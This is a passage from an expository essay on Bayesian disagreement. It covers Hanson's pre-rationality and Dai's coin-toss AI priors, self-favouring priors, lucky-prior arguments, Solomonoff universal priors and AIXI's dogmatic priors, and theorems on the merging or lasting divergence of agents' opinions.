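In the column for independent tosses, the probability of heads given that the programmer installed 0.6 is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, as pre-rationality requires. But it is also 0.6 given that the programmer installed 0.4, when it should be 0.4. Changing the AI's probability of heads on the later toss doesn't help, because independence makes the two conditional probabilities equal and pre-rationality requires them to differ.

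The last column gives the only pre-prior that satisfies the condition and treats the programmer's coin as fair. However, an AI with this pre-prior believes that the programmer's toss was somehow correlated with a toss that hadn't happened yet. Under this pre-prior, if the later toss lands heads, there is a 60 percent chance that the programmer had installed the prior of 0.6.

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski (2018) reads Dai as objecting that Hanson's condition makes an agent believe that a rational process created it. The last column does seem to show such a belief. Hanson denied that his condition implies this and said the point is for an agent to take into account the information in how it was created. The dispute is therefore about what the AI should do with that information.

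### Neither AI moves by conditioning

Suppose the programmer builds two AIs and tosses a coin once to set both priors. On heads, machine 1 gets the prior of 0.6 and machine 2 gets 0.4, and on tails the priors are swapped. The coin lands heads. We can call the AI on machine 1 the optimist and the AI on machine 2 the pessimist. They inspect each other completely and also read the programmer's log of the toss.

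Both AIs think the log is irrelevant to the later toss, so conditioning on it leaves the optimist's probability at 0.6 and the pessimist's at 0.4. If either has to change its probability, a rule other than conditioning must require it.

Hanson proposed, in reply to Dai, that an agent whose prior doesn't fit a reasonable pre-prior should replace its prior with the one the condition requires and treat the old prior only as a label. The optimist would then use its pre-prior to calculate the probability of heads, given that machine 1 received the prior labelled "0.6".

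Dai pointed out that this doesn't change anything. The optimist's pre-prior is the one with independent tosses, which gives heads a probability of 0.6 whatever the label, so the optimist gets its old prior back. The optimist failed to be pre-rational because of what it would have believed if the programmer's coin had landed the other way, and correcting its actual prior doesn't affect that. The pessimist, using a pre-prior built from its own opinions, likewise gets back to 0.4. If both used the same pre-prior, they would both end up with the probability it gives heads, but the optimist's only source of opinions about the later toss is the prior it is trying to repair.

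### An AI that can repair itself

Demski agrees with Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the AI's position, even if the AI violates no law of probability and has no way to escape that position. But Demski also thinks Dai's objection exposes a gap in the theory.

The gap concerns background information. People learn about genetics during their lives, so their pre-agents could not have known about it. Hanson therefore gives a version of the condition that includes background information *B*:

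*qᵢ*(*E* | *p*₁, …, *pₙ*, *B*) = *pᵢ*(*E* | *B*).

On Demski's reading, people have to correct for their genes once they learn about them, but they don't have to think that their genes are rational. This reading lacks an account of which priors would make an agent make this correction when it conditions on *B*.

Demski's example is a robot whose beliefs cosmic rays occasionally alter. Its designers can't fully shield it, but they can choose its probabilities so that if the damage isn't too great, the robot repairs itself when it finds evidence of a hit. Something similar would work for Dai's AIs. Let *B* be the statement that an irrelevant coin toss chose the AIs' priors, and let each AI start with a probability of 1/5 for *B*. The programmer could give them these probabilities:

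| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, if *B* is true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads, if *B* is false | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Heads overall | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When the AIs read the log, both condition on *B* and move to 0.5. They now satisfy Hanson's condition, since a pre-agent who knew *B* could give heads a probability of 0.5 whichever prior the machine had received. Their priors still differ, and if the AIs set aside the log, they would again give heads different probabilities. So when background information is included, pre-rationality requires agents to agree only after they have learned where their priors came from.

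The programmer had to supply the 0.5. If both AIs had a probability of 0.9 for heads given *B*, they would be just as pre-rational after reading the log. If the programmer had instead given the optimist 0.6 and the pessimist 0.4, as in Dai's original example, the AIs would have no way to repair their priors. The pre-rationality condition rules out such priors, but it gives an AI that already has one no reason to change it.

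In the discussion under Demski's post, Hanson answered that it is too much to ask for a method for becoming rational from any starting point, and that progress comes from slowly collecting constraints. Demski replied that the AI is hardly an arbitrary starting point, because it is fully rational by the usual standards. Demski also compared pre-rationality to the Nash equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Theorists could define it before they knew how players might reach it, but they later found that reaching it is often difficult, which counts somewhat against it as a standard of rationality.

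The AI might also ask why it should care about a condition on its pre-prior. The pre-agent never existed to place bets, so no bookmaker can make the AI lose money for failing the condition. Demski doubts that a rule about pre-priors can bind an agent that doesn't use them, but thinks something in Hanson's argument may be worth saving.

### The case for meeting in the middle

The symmetry between 0.6 and 0.4 makes 0.5 look like the obvious compromise, and we can argue for it without pre-rationality by averaging an AI's squared error over both results of the programmer's toss. If the later toss lands heads, an AI at 0.6 has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16 and an AI at 0.4 has a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36, for an average of 0.26. If the AI moved to 0.5 in either case, its squared error would be 0.25. The averages are the same if the later toss lands tails. Someone who didn't know how the programmer's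 coin would land should therefore prefer AIs that move to 0.5.

The optimist does know, however. By its own probabilities, its expected error is 0.24 if it stays at 0.6 and 0.25 if it moves to 0.5. Dai suggested that it might still move as part of a bargain with the AI it would have been if the programmer's coin had landed the other way. The two possible AIs can't communicate, but they are so alike that each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have done so too. This inference works only for 0.5, because no other number is symmetrical between them. By the optimist's probabilities, the bargain raises its own expected error by 0.01 and lowers the other AI's by 0.03, from 0.28 at a prior of 0.4 to 0.25. Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on whether the optimist cares about the accuracy of an AI that doesn't exist. Dai wasn't sure that the AIs should literally change their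 beliefs.

Commenters on Demski's post argued about a rougher version of the same idea. Suppose every person rolls a die at birth for each of many propositions and takes a tenth of the number rolled as their prior. One commenter asked why anybody should move to the average, 0.35, since averaging many worthless predictions produces another worthless prediction. Another answered that moving to the average removes random variation without adding bias. The move lowers the average squared error by about 0.03, whether a proposition is true or false. But this improvement is an average over the rolls. Someone who rolls a 1 for a false proposition makes their prediction worse by moving from 0.1 to 0.35.

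The choice of average also matters. Averaging the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.5, and so does averaging their log odds and converting back to a probability. For 0.9 and 0.4, however, averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, while averaging the log odds gives about 0.71. LessWrong's *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives an example in which a drunk programmer sets an AI's general optimism somewhere between −100 and +100 by mashing the number pad. The AI has good reason to distrust its setting, but the middle of the scale is also arbitrary because it depends on where the programmer put the zero.

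### A dispute about the programmer's coin

Both AIs can be pre-rational without changing their priors if their pre-priors differ. The optimist, on machine 1, could think that the later toss has a 0.6 chance of landing heads if the programmer's coin lands heads, and a 0.4 chance if it lands tails. The pessimist, on machine 2, could think the chance is 0.4 if the programmer's coin lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails. Each AI's prior then fits its own pre-prior. The AIs disagree about whether heads on the programmer's coin makes heads on the later toss more or less likely, which is the kind of "origin dispute" in the title of Hanson's paper.

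Transparency would not resolve this dispute. Both AIs can read the log, but it contains only one toss, and they already agree that it landed heads. If the programmer had built thousands of pairs, each with its own later toss, the AIs could count how often the later toss matched the logged one. The optimist would expect a match 60 percent of the time and the pessimist 40 percent.

Most people would find both AIs ridiculous, since no known mechanism connects the two coins. But this judgment depends on our scientific knowledge of coins, and a coherent prior need not agree with science. Hanson's theorems show what an agent must believe to be pre-rational and keep a prior that differs from another agent's, but they don't show that this belief is false.

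If the AIs had the same pre-prior, *q*, both priors would have to equal *q*(*E* | *p*₁, *p*₂), so *p*₁(*E*) = *p*₂(*E*) and the AIs would share a prior, which would rule out the dispute. But requiring the same pre-prior moves the common prior assumption up a level, and somebody who rejected it for priors can reject it for pre-priors too. A further model of where the pre-priors came from would face the same problem. Hanson avoids the assumption by relying on each agent's own view of its origins. If the optimist accepts that swapping the priors would have made no difference to the later toss, the corollary applies to the optimist whatever the pessimist thinks.

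The two copies of the sensor program in the previous section are in the same position. Each was 90 percent confident that its own machine had the working sensor. Their shared table satisfies Hanson's condition if we treat it as their pre-prior, but only because the table assigns a higher probability to the program being on the machine whose sensor works. If the engineer's records show that the allocation had nothing to do with the sensors, a copy that accepts this can't be pre-rational and stay 90 percent confident.

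### Priors an agent could not have had

The corollary also fails to apply if an agent gives the swapped assignment a probability of zero, because its probability for heads given the swap is then undefined. Suppose both AIs are certain that machine 1 was always going to get 0.6 and machine 2 was always going to get 0.4. The optimist's pre-prior probability for heads is 0.6, the pessimist's is 0.4, and both AIs are pre-rational. They agree completely about where their priors came from and disagree only about the later toss. So, without the assumption that the priors could have been assigned differently, different priors do not require an origin dispute.

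Dai's AIs can't take this way out once they have read that a fair coin decided their priors. Before the toss, the other result was as likely as the one that occurred, so a pre-agent who knew the programmer would toss a coin would have to give each result a probability of 1/2. This way out is more plausible for AIs whose programmer chose the numbers deliberately, although there is usually some earlier event that might have led the programmer to choose differently.

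Hanson's model requires only that the programmer could have installed a prior of 0.4 on machine 1. A defender of the escape might say instead that an AI with that prior would not have been the optimist, but the model doesn't depend on whether the optimist could have had it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, raised the issue of identity with an example of his own. A lottery with three-digit tickets gives away kits for building an AI. Rational Riana wins one and builds an AI that assigns every ticket a 1/1000 chance of winning. Had the draw gone differently, the kit would have gone to Superstitious Sally, who believes tickets are much more likely to win when she holds them, and Sally's AI would have assigned her next ticket a 1/10 chance. Yudkowsky thought that if Riana's AI counts Sally's as another version of itself, it can rationally consider that version irrational.

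To be pre-rational, Riana's AI would have to think that if Sally had built it, her next ticket would have had a 1/10 chance of winning. It obviously shouldn't think that. It also shouldn't average 1/1000 and 1/10, because the result is about 1/20, roughly fifty times the chance implied by the number of tickets. A rule that always made agents average their beliefs with those of the versions of themselves they might have been would force sensible agents to take every possible crazy programmer into account.

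Hanson agreed that someone who reasonably believes "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational by his definition. He said his main aim was to show that people who aren't crazy, and who commonly believe this of one another, do not agree to disagree. His concession is considerable, because it means an agent can fail the condition through no fault of its own. To apply the argument, we first have to decide which possible priors are crazy, and pre-rationality provides no test for that. The optimist can't point to anything comparable to Riana's thousand tickets that makes 0.6 better than 0.4.

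### Self-favouring priors and honest disagreement

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) approach the origins of priors through the standards of rationality that people apply to one another, without trying to settle which differences in priors are rational. They call a disagreement honest if the people involved meet the standards they apply to others, and they conclude that most disagreements are dishonest.

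They see the problem as *self-favouring* priors. For example, John believes, independently of any evidence, that he reasons better than Mary, and Mary believes the reverse. John even accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary the better reasoner. The two can then disagree about almost anything, because people's first impressions of a topic depend on accidents such as mood and how someone first described it to them, and people who trust their own impressions more than other people's will continue to disagree.

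Cowen and Hanson say that such priors violate *indexical independence*. John's experience, education and intelligence may help predict whether he is right about something. Once all of that is known, learning that the person asking is John shouldn't help. The line "I am smarter" in Aumann's two programs and the sensor program both break this rule.

People seem to hold others to something like this norm. They complain about a manager who gives himself the important presentation, or a judge who stays on a case he has an interest in. Yet Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

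To estimate how many people have only honest disagreements, Cowen and Hanson define a *meta-rational* person as an honest truth-seeker who understands the theory of disagreement and follows the standards that most people uphold. If *N* people each have *C* long conversations with random partners, and a fraction *f* of them are meta-rational, about *f*²*CN*/2 pairs should discover this about each other and stop disagreeing about subjects where each might favour themselves. With two billion people, a hundred conversations each and one meta-rational person in ten thousand, there should be a thousand such pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from possible cases involving cults or devoted fans. This evidence is informal, and a pair who had quietly stopped arguing might go unnoticed.

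They also offer a reason why people who accept some common priors should accept many more. Most philosophers expect a person's beliefs today and tomorrow to come from the same prior. If this is because today's self is the immediate cause of tomorrow's, the same reasoning implies that parents and children share a prior and, through a common ancestor, so does everyone alive. People who reject this conclusion usually allow priors to differ from conception. But human DNA is too short to encode a detailed opinion on every topic that people argue about. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* similarly counts different friends or teachers as part of a person's evidence, and questions whether the differences in priors could be in DNA at conception. A few inherited attitudes could still cause many disagreements, and a belief in one's own superior reasoning would be enough.

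The charge of dishonesty applies only partly to fully transparent agents. People can hide a self-favouring prior from themselves by pointing to some project that went well, whereas an agent that can read its own prior can't. But an AI could have such a prior, and if it admitted this and criticised nobody else for having one, its disagreements would be honest by Cowen and Hanson's definition.

### Standing by a lucky prior

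Some philosophers defend agents who keep their opinions after finding out that chance shaped them. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) describes twins, Jill and Jack, whose parents tossed a coin when the twins were infants to decide which one would get a treatment that makes arguments for the existence of God seem more persuasive. The other got a treatment with the opposite effect. Jill grew up believing in God and Jack grew up an atheist, although they had the same evidence.

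In Elga's view, how they should respond to learning this depends on how the treatments work. If a treatment puts Jill at risk of violating her own standards of reasoning, she should become less confident. She would be like a pilot who has worked out that there is enough fuel, then realises that the plane is so high that a lack of oxygen could have affected the calculation without the pilot noticing. But if the treatment gave Jill different standards and she is following them correctly, learning about it gives her no special reason for doubt.

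Jill may still feel uneasy, because her chance of ending up with an unjustified view seems to have been at least one half. Elga replies that this is a general sceptical worry, which the coin toss makes easier to notice but no worse. There have always been coherent but mistaken outlooks, and nobody has independent proof of having avoided them.

Elga also argues that the alternative is absurd. If nobody could reasonably stand by a judgment while believing that a coin toss had determined it, Jill could never reasonably accept what her parents told her, even after seeing the drugs and a video of the toss. Elga assumes that the treatment affects the judgment Jill reaches after taking the toss into account. The optimist is in the same situation, since the programmer's coin determined the probability it has after reading the log. On Elga's view, the optimist may stay at 0.6 and call itself lucky,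 and the pessimist may do the same at 0.4.

Schechter replies in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* that Elga has overlooked a need for explanation. Suppose you believe that God gave you your standards of reasoning, and compare a story in which God benevolently chose the correct ones with a story in which God tossed coins to pick from many coherent sets. In both stories, coherent standards can be mistaken, and you have no independent proof that yours are correct. The coin-toss story is still far more unsettling. God's benevolence would explain why your standards are correct, but if coin tosses selected them, their being correct would be a remarkable accident. Schechter thinks that this should usually make people less confident, even if they have followed their own standards perfectly.

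Schechter also describes standards that require an agent to lower its confidence when it discovers that an irrelevant factor influenced its belief. The self-repairing AIs have priors of this kind. On both Elga's view and Schechter's, these AIs should lower their confidence after reading the log, because otherwise they would violate their own standards. The two views differ about agents whose standards contain no such requirement.

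Dai's original AIs are a difficult case for Schechter, who leaves open whether anyone can rationally have less than full confidence in their most fundamental rules of reasoning. A rule can hardly recommend that an agent not trust it. An AI's prior is about as fundamental as any of its standards, so the optimist may have nothing more basic from which to criticise its prior. The optimist can still recognise that it has no explanation of why 0.6 should be a better prior than 0.4. But this alone doesn't determine which prior it should adopt instead, and by its own probabilities every other number is worse.

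### Whether values would have to be averaged too

Dai worried that Hanson's argument would apply to values as well as beliefs. If an agent should treat the prior it received as information, perhaps it should do the same with its utility function, which represents what it wants, since the programmer could have chosen that by coin toss too. But new information changes an agent's beliefs about how to get what it wants without changing its utility function. A pre-agent that learned which values it was about to receive would therefore keep the values it already had. For the condition to hold, every version of the agent that the programmer might have created would need the same utility function. Dai considered this absurd and concluded that Hanson needed a reason to treat beliefs differently from values.

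Hanson's reason was that beliefs are about the world and values are about the agent. A change in the agent alone may therefore change its values, but it shouldn't change its beliefs about the world. This fits how people usually react. Someone who learns that a random gene made them like bitter food has no reason to like it less. Demski shares the reaction and finds it reasonable to average beliefs, but not values, with someone if only genetic chance explains the difference. Demski adds that the line between beliefs and values is somewhat fuzzy.

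The rescaling of Ann's and Bob's utilities shows how fuzzy the line between belief and preference can be. The same rescaling works for the optimist. It makes the same choices whether we describe it as giving heads a probability of 0.6, or as giving heads 0.5 and caring more about what happens after heads. Under the first description, the programmer's coin toss gave it an arbitrary belief, which Hanson would want it to correct, but under the second, the toss gave it an unusual preference, which it may keep.

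If the programmer stored probabilities and utilities separately, and the AI uses the probabilities to make predictions as well as choices, anyone who inspects it can see whether the coin determined its probabilities or its utilities. But an AI might store only the products of probabilities and utilities. It would then have no separate belief about the later toss to compare with the pessimist's, and pre-rationality would not determine what, if anything, it should change.

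## Two learners that define simplicity differently

A coin toss gave the optimist and the pessimist their priors, and neither had anything more basic to check them against. An objective rule for choosing priors would give every rational agent the same prior, whoever built it. The most ambitious candidate is the *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, introduced in 1964. It gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, one of the criteria Harsanyi suggested, and measures simplicity by the length of a computer program.

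### A prior over programs

Suppose all of a learner's data arrive as a string of zeros and ones. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program. If we feed it random bits, one coin toss at a time, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior of a string is the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. In the notation of Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the prior of a string *b* on a machine *U* is

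λ_U(*b*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)),

where the sum covers every program ρ that makes *U* print something starting with *b*, without counting a program again when extra bits follow it. To predict the next bit, the learner divides the prior of the longer string by the prior of the string it has seen.

A string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares a string of a thousand 9s with a string of a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program that prints the random digits has to contain all thousand of them.

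Neth's example is a learner that has seen ten zeros. In Python, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones forever", so a learner that used Python would expect another zero. But someone could design a language in which the second program is a single built-in instruction and the first takes several lines. Neth calls a machine that uses such a language "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed, so every green emerald seen so far has also been grue.

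Suppose Ann and Bob are programs that learn using universal priors, but Ann's reference machine is natural and Bob's is gruesome. After seeing ten zeros, Ann expects a zero and Bob expects a one. They can inspect each other's machines and confirm that both have followed Solomonoff's rule. But the rule doesn't specify which machine to use, so they can't use it to settle who is right.

The difference can be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string of a million coin tosses and a machine built around it. If the input starts with 0, this machine prints the string. If the input starts with 1, it passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine, so it can do whatever that machine can and is universal too. The ordinary machine gives the string a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000), and the machine built around the string gives it more than 1/2.

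### The price of a translation

There is a limit to how far two such priors can differ. The *invariance theorem*, in the form given in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that for any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*,

where K_U(*x*) is the complexity of *x* on *U*. To run a program written for *V* on *U*, one puts an interpreter in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever the program does, so it adds the same number of bits every time.

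Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a translation cost of *c* bits can change that weight by a factor of up to 2^*c*. Ten bits allow a factor of 1,024. (If translation costs ten bits in each direction, one hypothesis can gain while its rival loses, and the odds between them can shift by up to a million.)

To see how much evidence offsets this, take the fair coin and the coin that lands heads three times in four. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally long on Ann's machine, while on Bob's the weighted coin takes ten more bits than the fair one. Ann starts with odds of 1:1 for the weighted coin, and Bob starts with 1:1,024. Each head multiplies both agents' odds by 3/2, and each tail halves them. If the coin is weighted, four typical tosses contain three heads and one tail, which multiply the odds by 27/16.

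| Extra bits on Bob's machine | Factor in the odds | Heads in a row to offset it | Typical tosses of the weighted coin to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 18 | 53 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 35 | 106 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 171 | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | about 1.7 million | about 5.3 million |

After 53 typical tosses, Bob has only reached the even odds that Ann started with. By about 88 tosses, he is 99 percent confident that the coin is weighted, and his confidence is within one percentage point of Ann's.

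Suppose the data follow a fixed rule and the learner always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. Each mistake rules out programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and is never ruled out, so the learner makes at most *K* mistakes. Switching to a machine that needs a ten-bit translation program adds at most ten to this bound.

Ten mistakes are few over a lifetime of predictions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that *c* is small. In *Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic*, Dai describes the universal prior's long-run guarantee as a kind of magic. A commenter replied that the constant could be terrible, and that a guarantee about the limit doesn't much help someone whose first astronomically many guesses are bad.

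### Ten bits that never wear off

The translation cost can matter much more when a learner also chooses what to do. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. AIXI uses a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Both the rewards and the value of a course of action lie between 0 and 1.

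Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy, such as always doing nothing. They start with an ordinary universal prior and add an environment that behaves exactly as that prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever departs from that policy. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

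While the agent obeys, both parts of the prior give the same probability to everything it sees, so its observations never change the relative weights of the two parts. With ε = 0.001, the agent remains about 99.9 percent confident that disobedience would be punished. Even if departing from the policy would earn the maximum reward in the ordinary case, the expected value of departing is less than 0.001. So the agent obeys as long as the value of obeying under the ordinary prior is above 0.001.

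Leike and Hutter estimate that the ordinary machine's programs need at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic one. For ε = 0.001, that is ten bits. Ten extra bits added at most ten mistakes when the learner was only predicting, but here they can determine everything the agent ever does.

In one example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third bit correctly. An agent with a dogmatic prior for this policy sticks to it and does worse than random guessing. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat doesn't affect it and it predicts well. A second construction, the *indifference prior*, is for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with *m* random bits, so every action looks equally good.

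AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but it doesn't generally learn what its other actions would have led to, because it never takes them. Reading another agent's records might help. If Bob departed from the policy and nothing bad happened, Ann could take this as evidence that she would be safe too. But Bob's safe departure is just as probable under a prior on which the punishment applies only to Ann, so reading about it wouldn't change her mind.

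Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. They describe a modified agent that explores more and approaches the best possible reward on average, whatever its reference machine. However, the agent has to try things that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and it can meet this standard by entering a trap where there is nothing left to gain.

### The search for a natural machine

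Most people would call both the dogmatic machine and Müller's second machine unnatural. If there were a precise test for unnaturalness, Ann and Bob could apply it to their own machines.

One proposal is to call a machine natural if a short program can interpret it on a reference machine that everybody accepts. Müller's second machine fails this test on any ordinary reference machine, because its interpreter would have to contain the million-bit string. But somebody must first choose the reference machine, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that looking for the most natural one is circular. It argues that the exact choice matters little as long as the machine is intuitively natural, since natural machines should have short interpreters for one another. This is reasonable for prediction from plentiful data, but for an agent like AIXI, ten bits were enough to cause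 trouble. Also requiring a short translation in the other direction would rule out the dogmatic machine if its policy took a long program to describe, but not if the policy were "do nothing", which takes a very short one.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by comparing how easily machines imitate one another. The second machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary one needs a million bits to imitate the second. Müller imagined a random walk in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, that share could measure how natural the machine was.

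No such stable shares exist. Müller constructed an endless series of machines, each more likely than the last to turn into its successor, so the walk can move along the series forever and never return. Müller compares this to a computer virus. Other methods seem likely to fail too, because any computable renaming of the output strings turns one set of machines into another with the same structure, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original names.

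Physics might provide a standard instead. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine and defining a message's complexity as the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. Ann and Bob live in the same universe, so this would give them the same measure. But they would need to know a good deal of physics to apply it, which they are supposed to learn by conditioning a prior they already have.

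According to the same paper, Solomonoff had found an objective machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. He considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary part of the theory, because a good reference machine should reflect what the learner already knows. If so, two learners with different background knowledge should use different machines. But if they are transparent, they can pool that knowledge as evidence, and they must still decide which machine to use without any background knowledge.

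### Sharing an endless stream of data

Agents that have not agreed on a machine can still appeal to Savage's point that enough observations bring people's opinions closer together. Stewart and Nielsen (2018) point out in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* that Bayesians often use this point to answer the complaint that priors are subjective. Its strongest support is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962.

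Suppose Ann and Bob watch the same endless stream of data, and each has a prior over every way it could go. The theorem requires that the two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events. Both agents then assign probability 1 to the claim that their predictions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the future of the stream shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. If Ann's prior gives positive probability to every event that Bob's does, but not the reverse, only Bob can be certain that their predictions will merge.

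The proof follows the ratio between the probabilities that Ann and Bob gave to the data so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio converges to a positive number. If their predictions stayed far apart, new data would keep changing the ratio.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents watching a coin. One starts as if it had updated a uniform prior after seeing seven tails, and the other as if it had seen seven heads. The first therefore gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the second 8/9. After 600 tosses, about 64 percent of them heads, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 63.5 and 64.7 percent.

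They agree less well about the distant future. There is still an event on which they differ by 23 percentage points, namely that the long-run share of heads will be above a value close to 64 percent. By QuantEcon's approximation, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tosses, so it would take about 340,000 tosses to bring it below one point. (Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this simulation. The coin's chance of heads was fixed at exactly 0.65, a value to which both agents give probability zero. A different theorem shows that they merge here too.)

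The agents' priors are still 1/9 and 8/9. Even after seeing the data, they disagree about how probable it was beforehand, since the second agent had given the observed sequence about 59 times the probability that the first had.

When the condition fails, the agents' probabilities may never converge. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.6 and Bob is certain that it is 0.4. Both give every finite sequence of heads and tails a positive probability. But each is certain of a long-run frequency of heads that the other rules out, and no number of tosses will change either agent's probability for the next toss.

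Universal priors satisfy the condition. For any two of them, the invariance theorem implies that each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Neth concludes that all universal priors almost surely merge, whatever their reference machines. He adds that this doesn't guarantee agreement after any particular number of observations. Ann and Bob can still make opposite predictions after ten zeros, or after a million if their machines are different enough.

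No program can compute a universal prior, so in practice Ann and Bob would have to use computable approximations, and Neth shows that these need not merge. The reason comes from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable prior, a program can generate an infinite string by writing, at each step, the bit that the prior makes less likely, with a fixed choice in case of a tie. The prior never gives the next bit of this string a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole string probability zero. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable string, and two approximations can rule out different ones.

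For example, suppose Ann treats every toss as fair and independent. Bob gives that hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and gives the other 1/2 to an endless string of zeros, to which Ann gives probability 0. After ten zeros, Bob is 99.9 percent confident that the zeros will never stop. Ann still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, and would do so after any number of zeros. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if Bob allows something that Ann rules out, he must also give a positive probability to the same evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. Here that probability is 1/2.

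Ann can read Bob's prior and see that he would learn a pattern she can't. Her own prior assigns the pattern zero probability, so conditioning gives her no reason to add it.

### Signals that could mean two things

Even when the Blackwell–Dubins condition holds, it guarantees only that the agents' predictions about the data will merge. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that two agents can agree about every future observation and still disagree about what the observations mean.

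In the basic setting, the world is in state A or state B, and both agents see an endless sequence of signals, each either *a* or *b*. They know each other's priors. If both are sure that *a* is the more common signal in state A and *b* in state B, they will eventually agree about the state. The result changes if they are slightly unsure which signal is more common in each state.

Their 2006 paper mentions a simple version. Suppose Ann and Bob both give probability 0.9 to the signals being reliable, meaning that 70 percent will match the state, and 0.1 to their being misleading, meaning that only 30 percent will. Ann gives state A a prior probability of 1/3 and Bob gives it 2/3. In the long run, 70 percent of the signals are *a*. Either the state is A and the signals are reliable, or it is B and they are misleading. Ann and Bob both consider reliable signals nine times as likely as misleading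 ones, so Ann's odds on A go from 1:2 to 9:2 and Bob's go from 2:1 to 18:1. Ann ends up at 0.82 and Bob at 0.95. More signals won't bring them closer, because both already know the long-run share of *a*.

Acemoglu and his co-authors' main example produces a larger gap with less uncertainty. Give Ann and Bob the same priors for the state as before, but let them differ slightly about the signals. Ann is 99 percent sure that the share of matching signals is within half a percentage point of 70 percent, and Bob is equally sure that it is within half a point of 75. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the signals are uninformative and any share is equally likely. Their final probabilities for state A depend on the long-run share of *a*:

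| Long-run share of *a* | Ann | Bob | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.33 | almost 1 | about 0.67 |
| 70% | almost 1 | 0.67 | about 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 30% | almost 0 | 0.67 | about 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.33 | almost 0 | about 0.33 |

When the share is 70 percent, Ann finds what she expected and becomes nearly certain of state A. Bob expected 75 percent, so he concludes that the signals were uninformative and stays at 2/3. Whatever the share is, they end up at least about 1/3 apart, and in two of the rows they disagree twice as much as they did before seeing the data. Before the first signal arrives, each is about 99 percent sure of learning the true state, and equally sure that the other won't. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "agreement to eventually disagree".

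This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins. If 70 percent of the signals are *a*, both agents come to expect the same share in future signals. They disagree only about the state, which the signals don't determine.

The paper uses an example about nuclear residue to argue that finding more of the signal associated with A can reasonably make an agent less confident of A. Residue at three sites in a country looks like strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building would suggest that something is wrong with the detectors.

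A better objection is that the example depends on sharp boundaries, since Bob abandons his reading of the signals as soon as the share leaves a narrow window. The paper's more general results partly support this objection. As the uncertainty about the signals shrinks, lasting disagreement disappears if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off fast enough, as in a normal distribution, but it can remain if the probability falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Even then, the agents' beliefs can be close for a long time before they separate, so agents who agree now may disagree later.

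Other kinds of background belief can have a similar effect. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes Freeborn's earlier model, in which agents' beliefs about a claim are linked to other beliefs, such as how reliable a source is. The agents agree about how these beliefs are connected. The same evidence brings their overall probability distributions closer together but can still push their probabilities for the claim itself further apart.

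### Where prior differences remain

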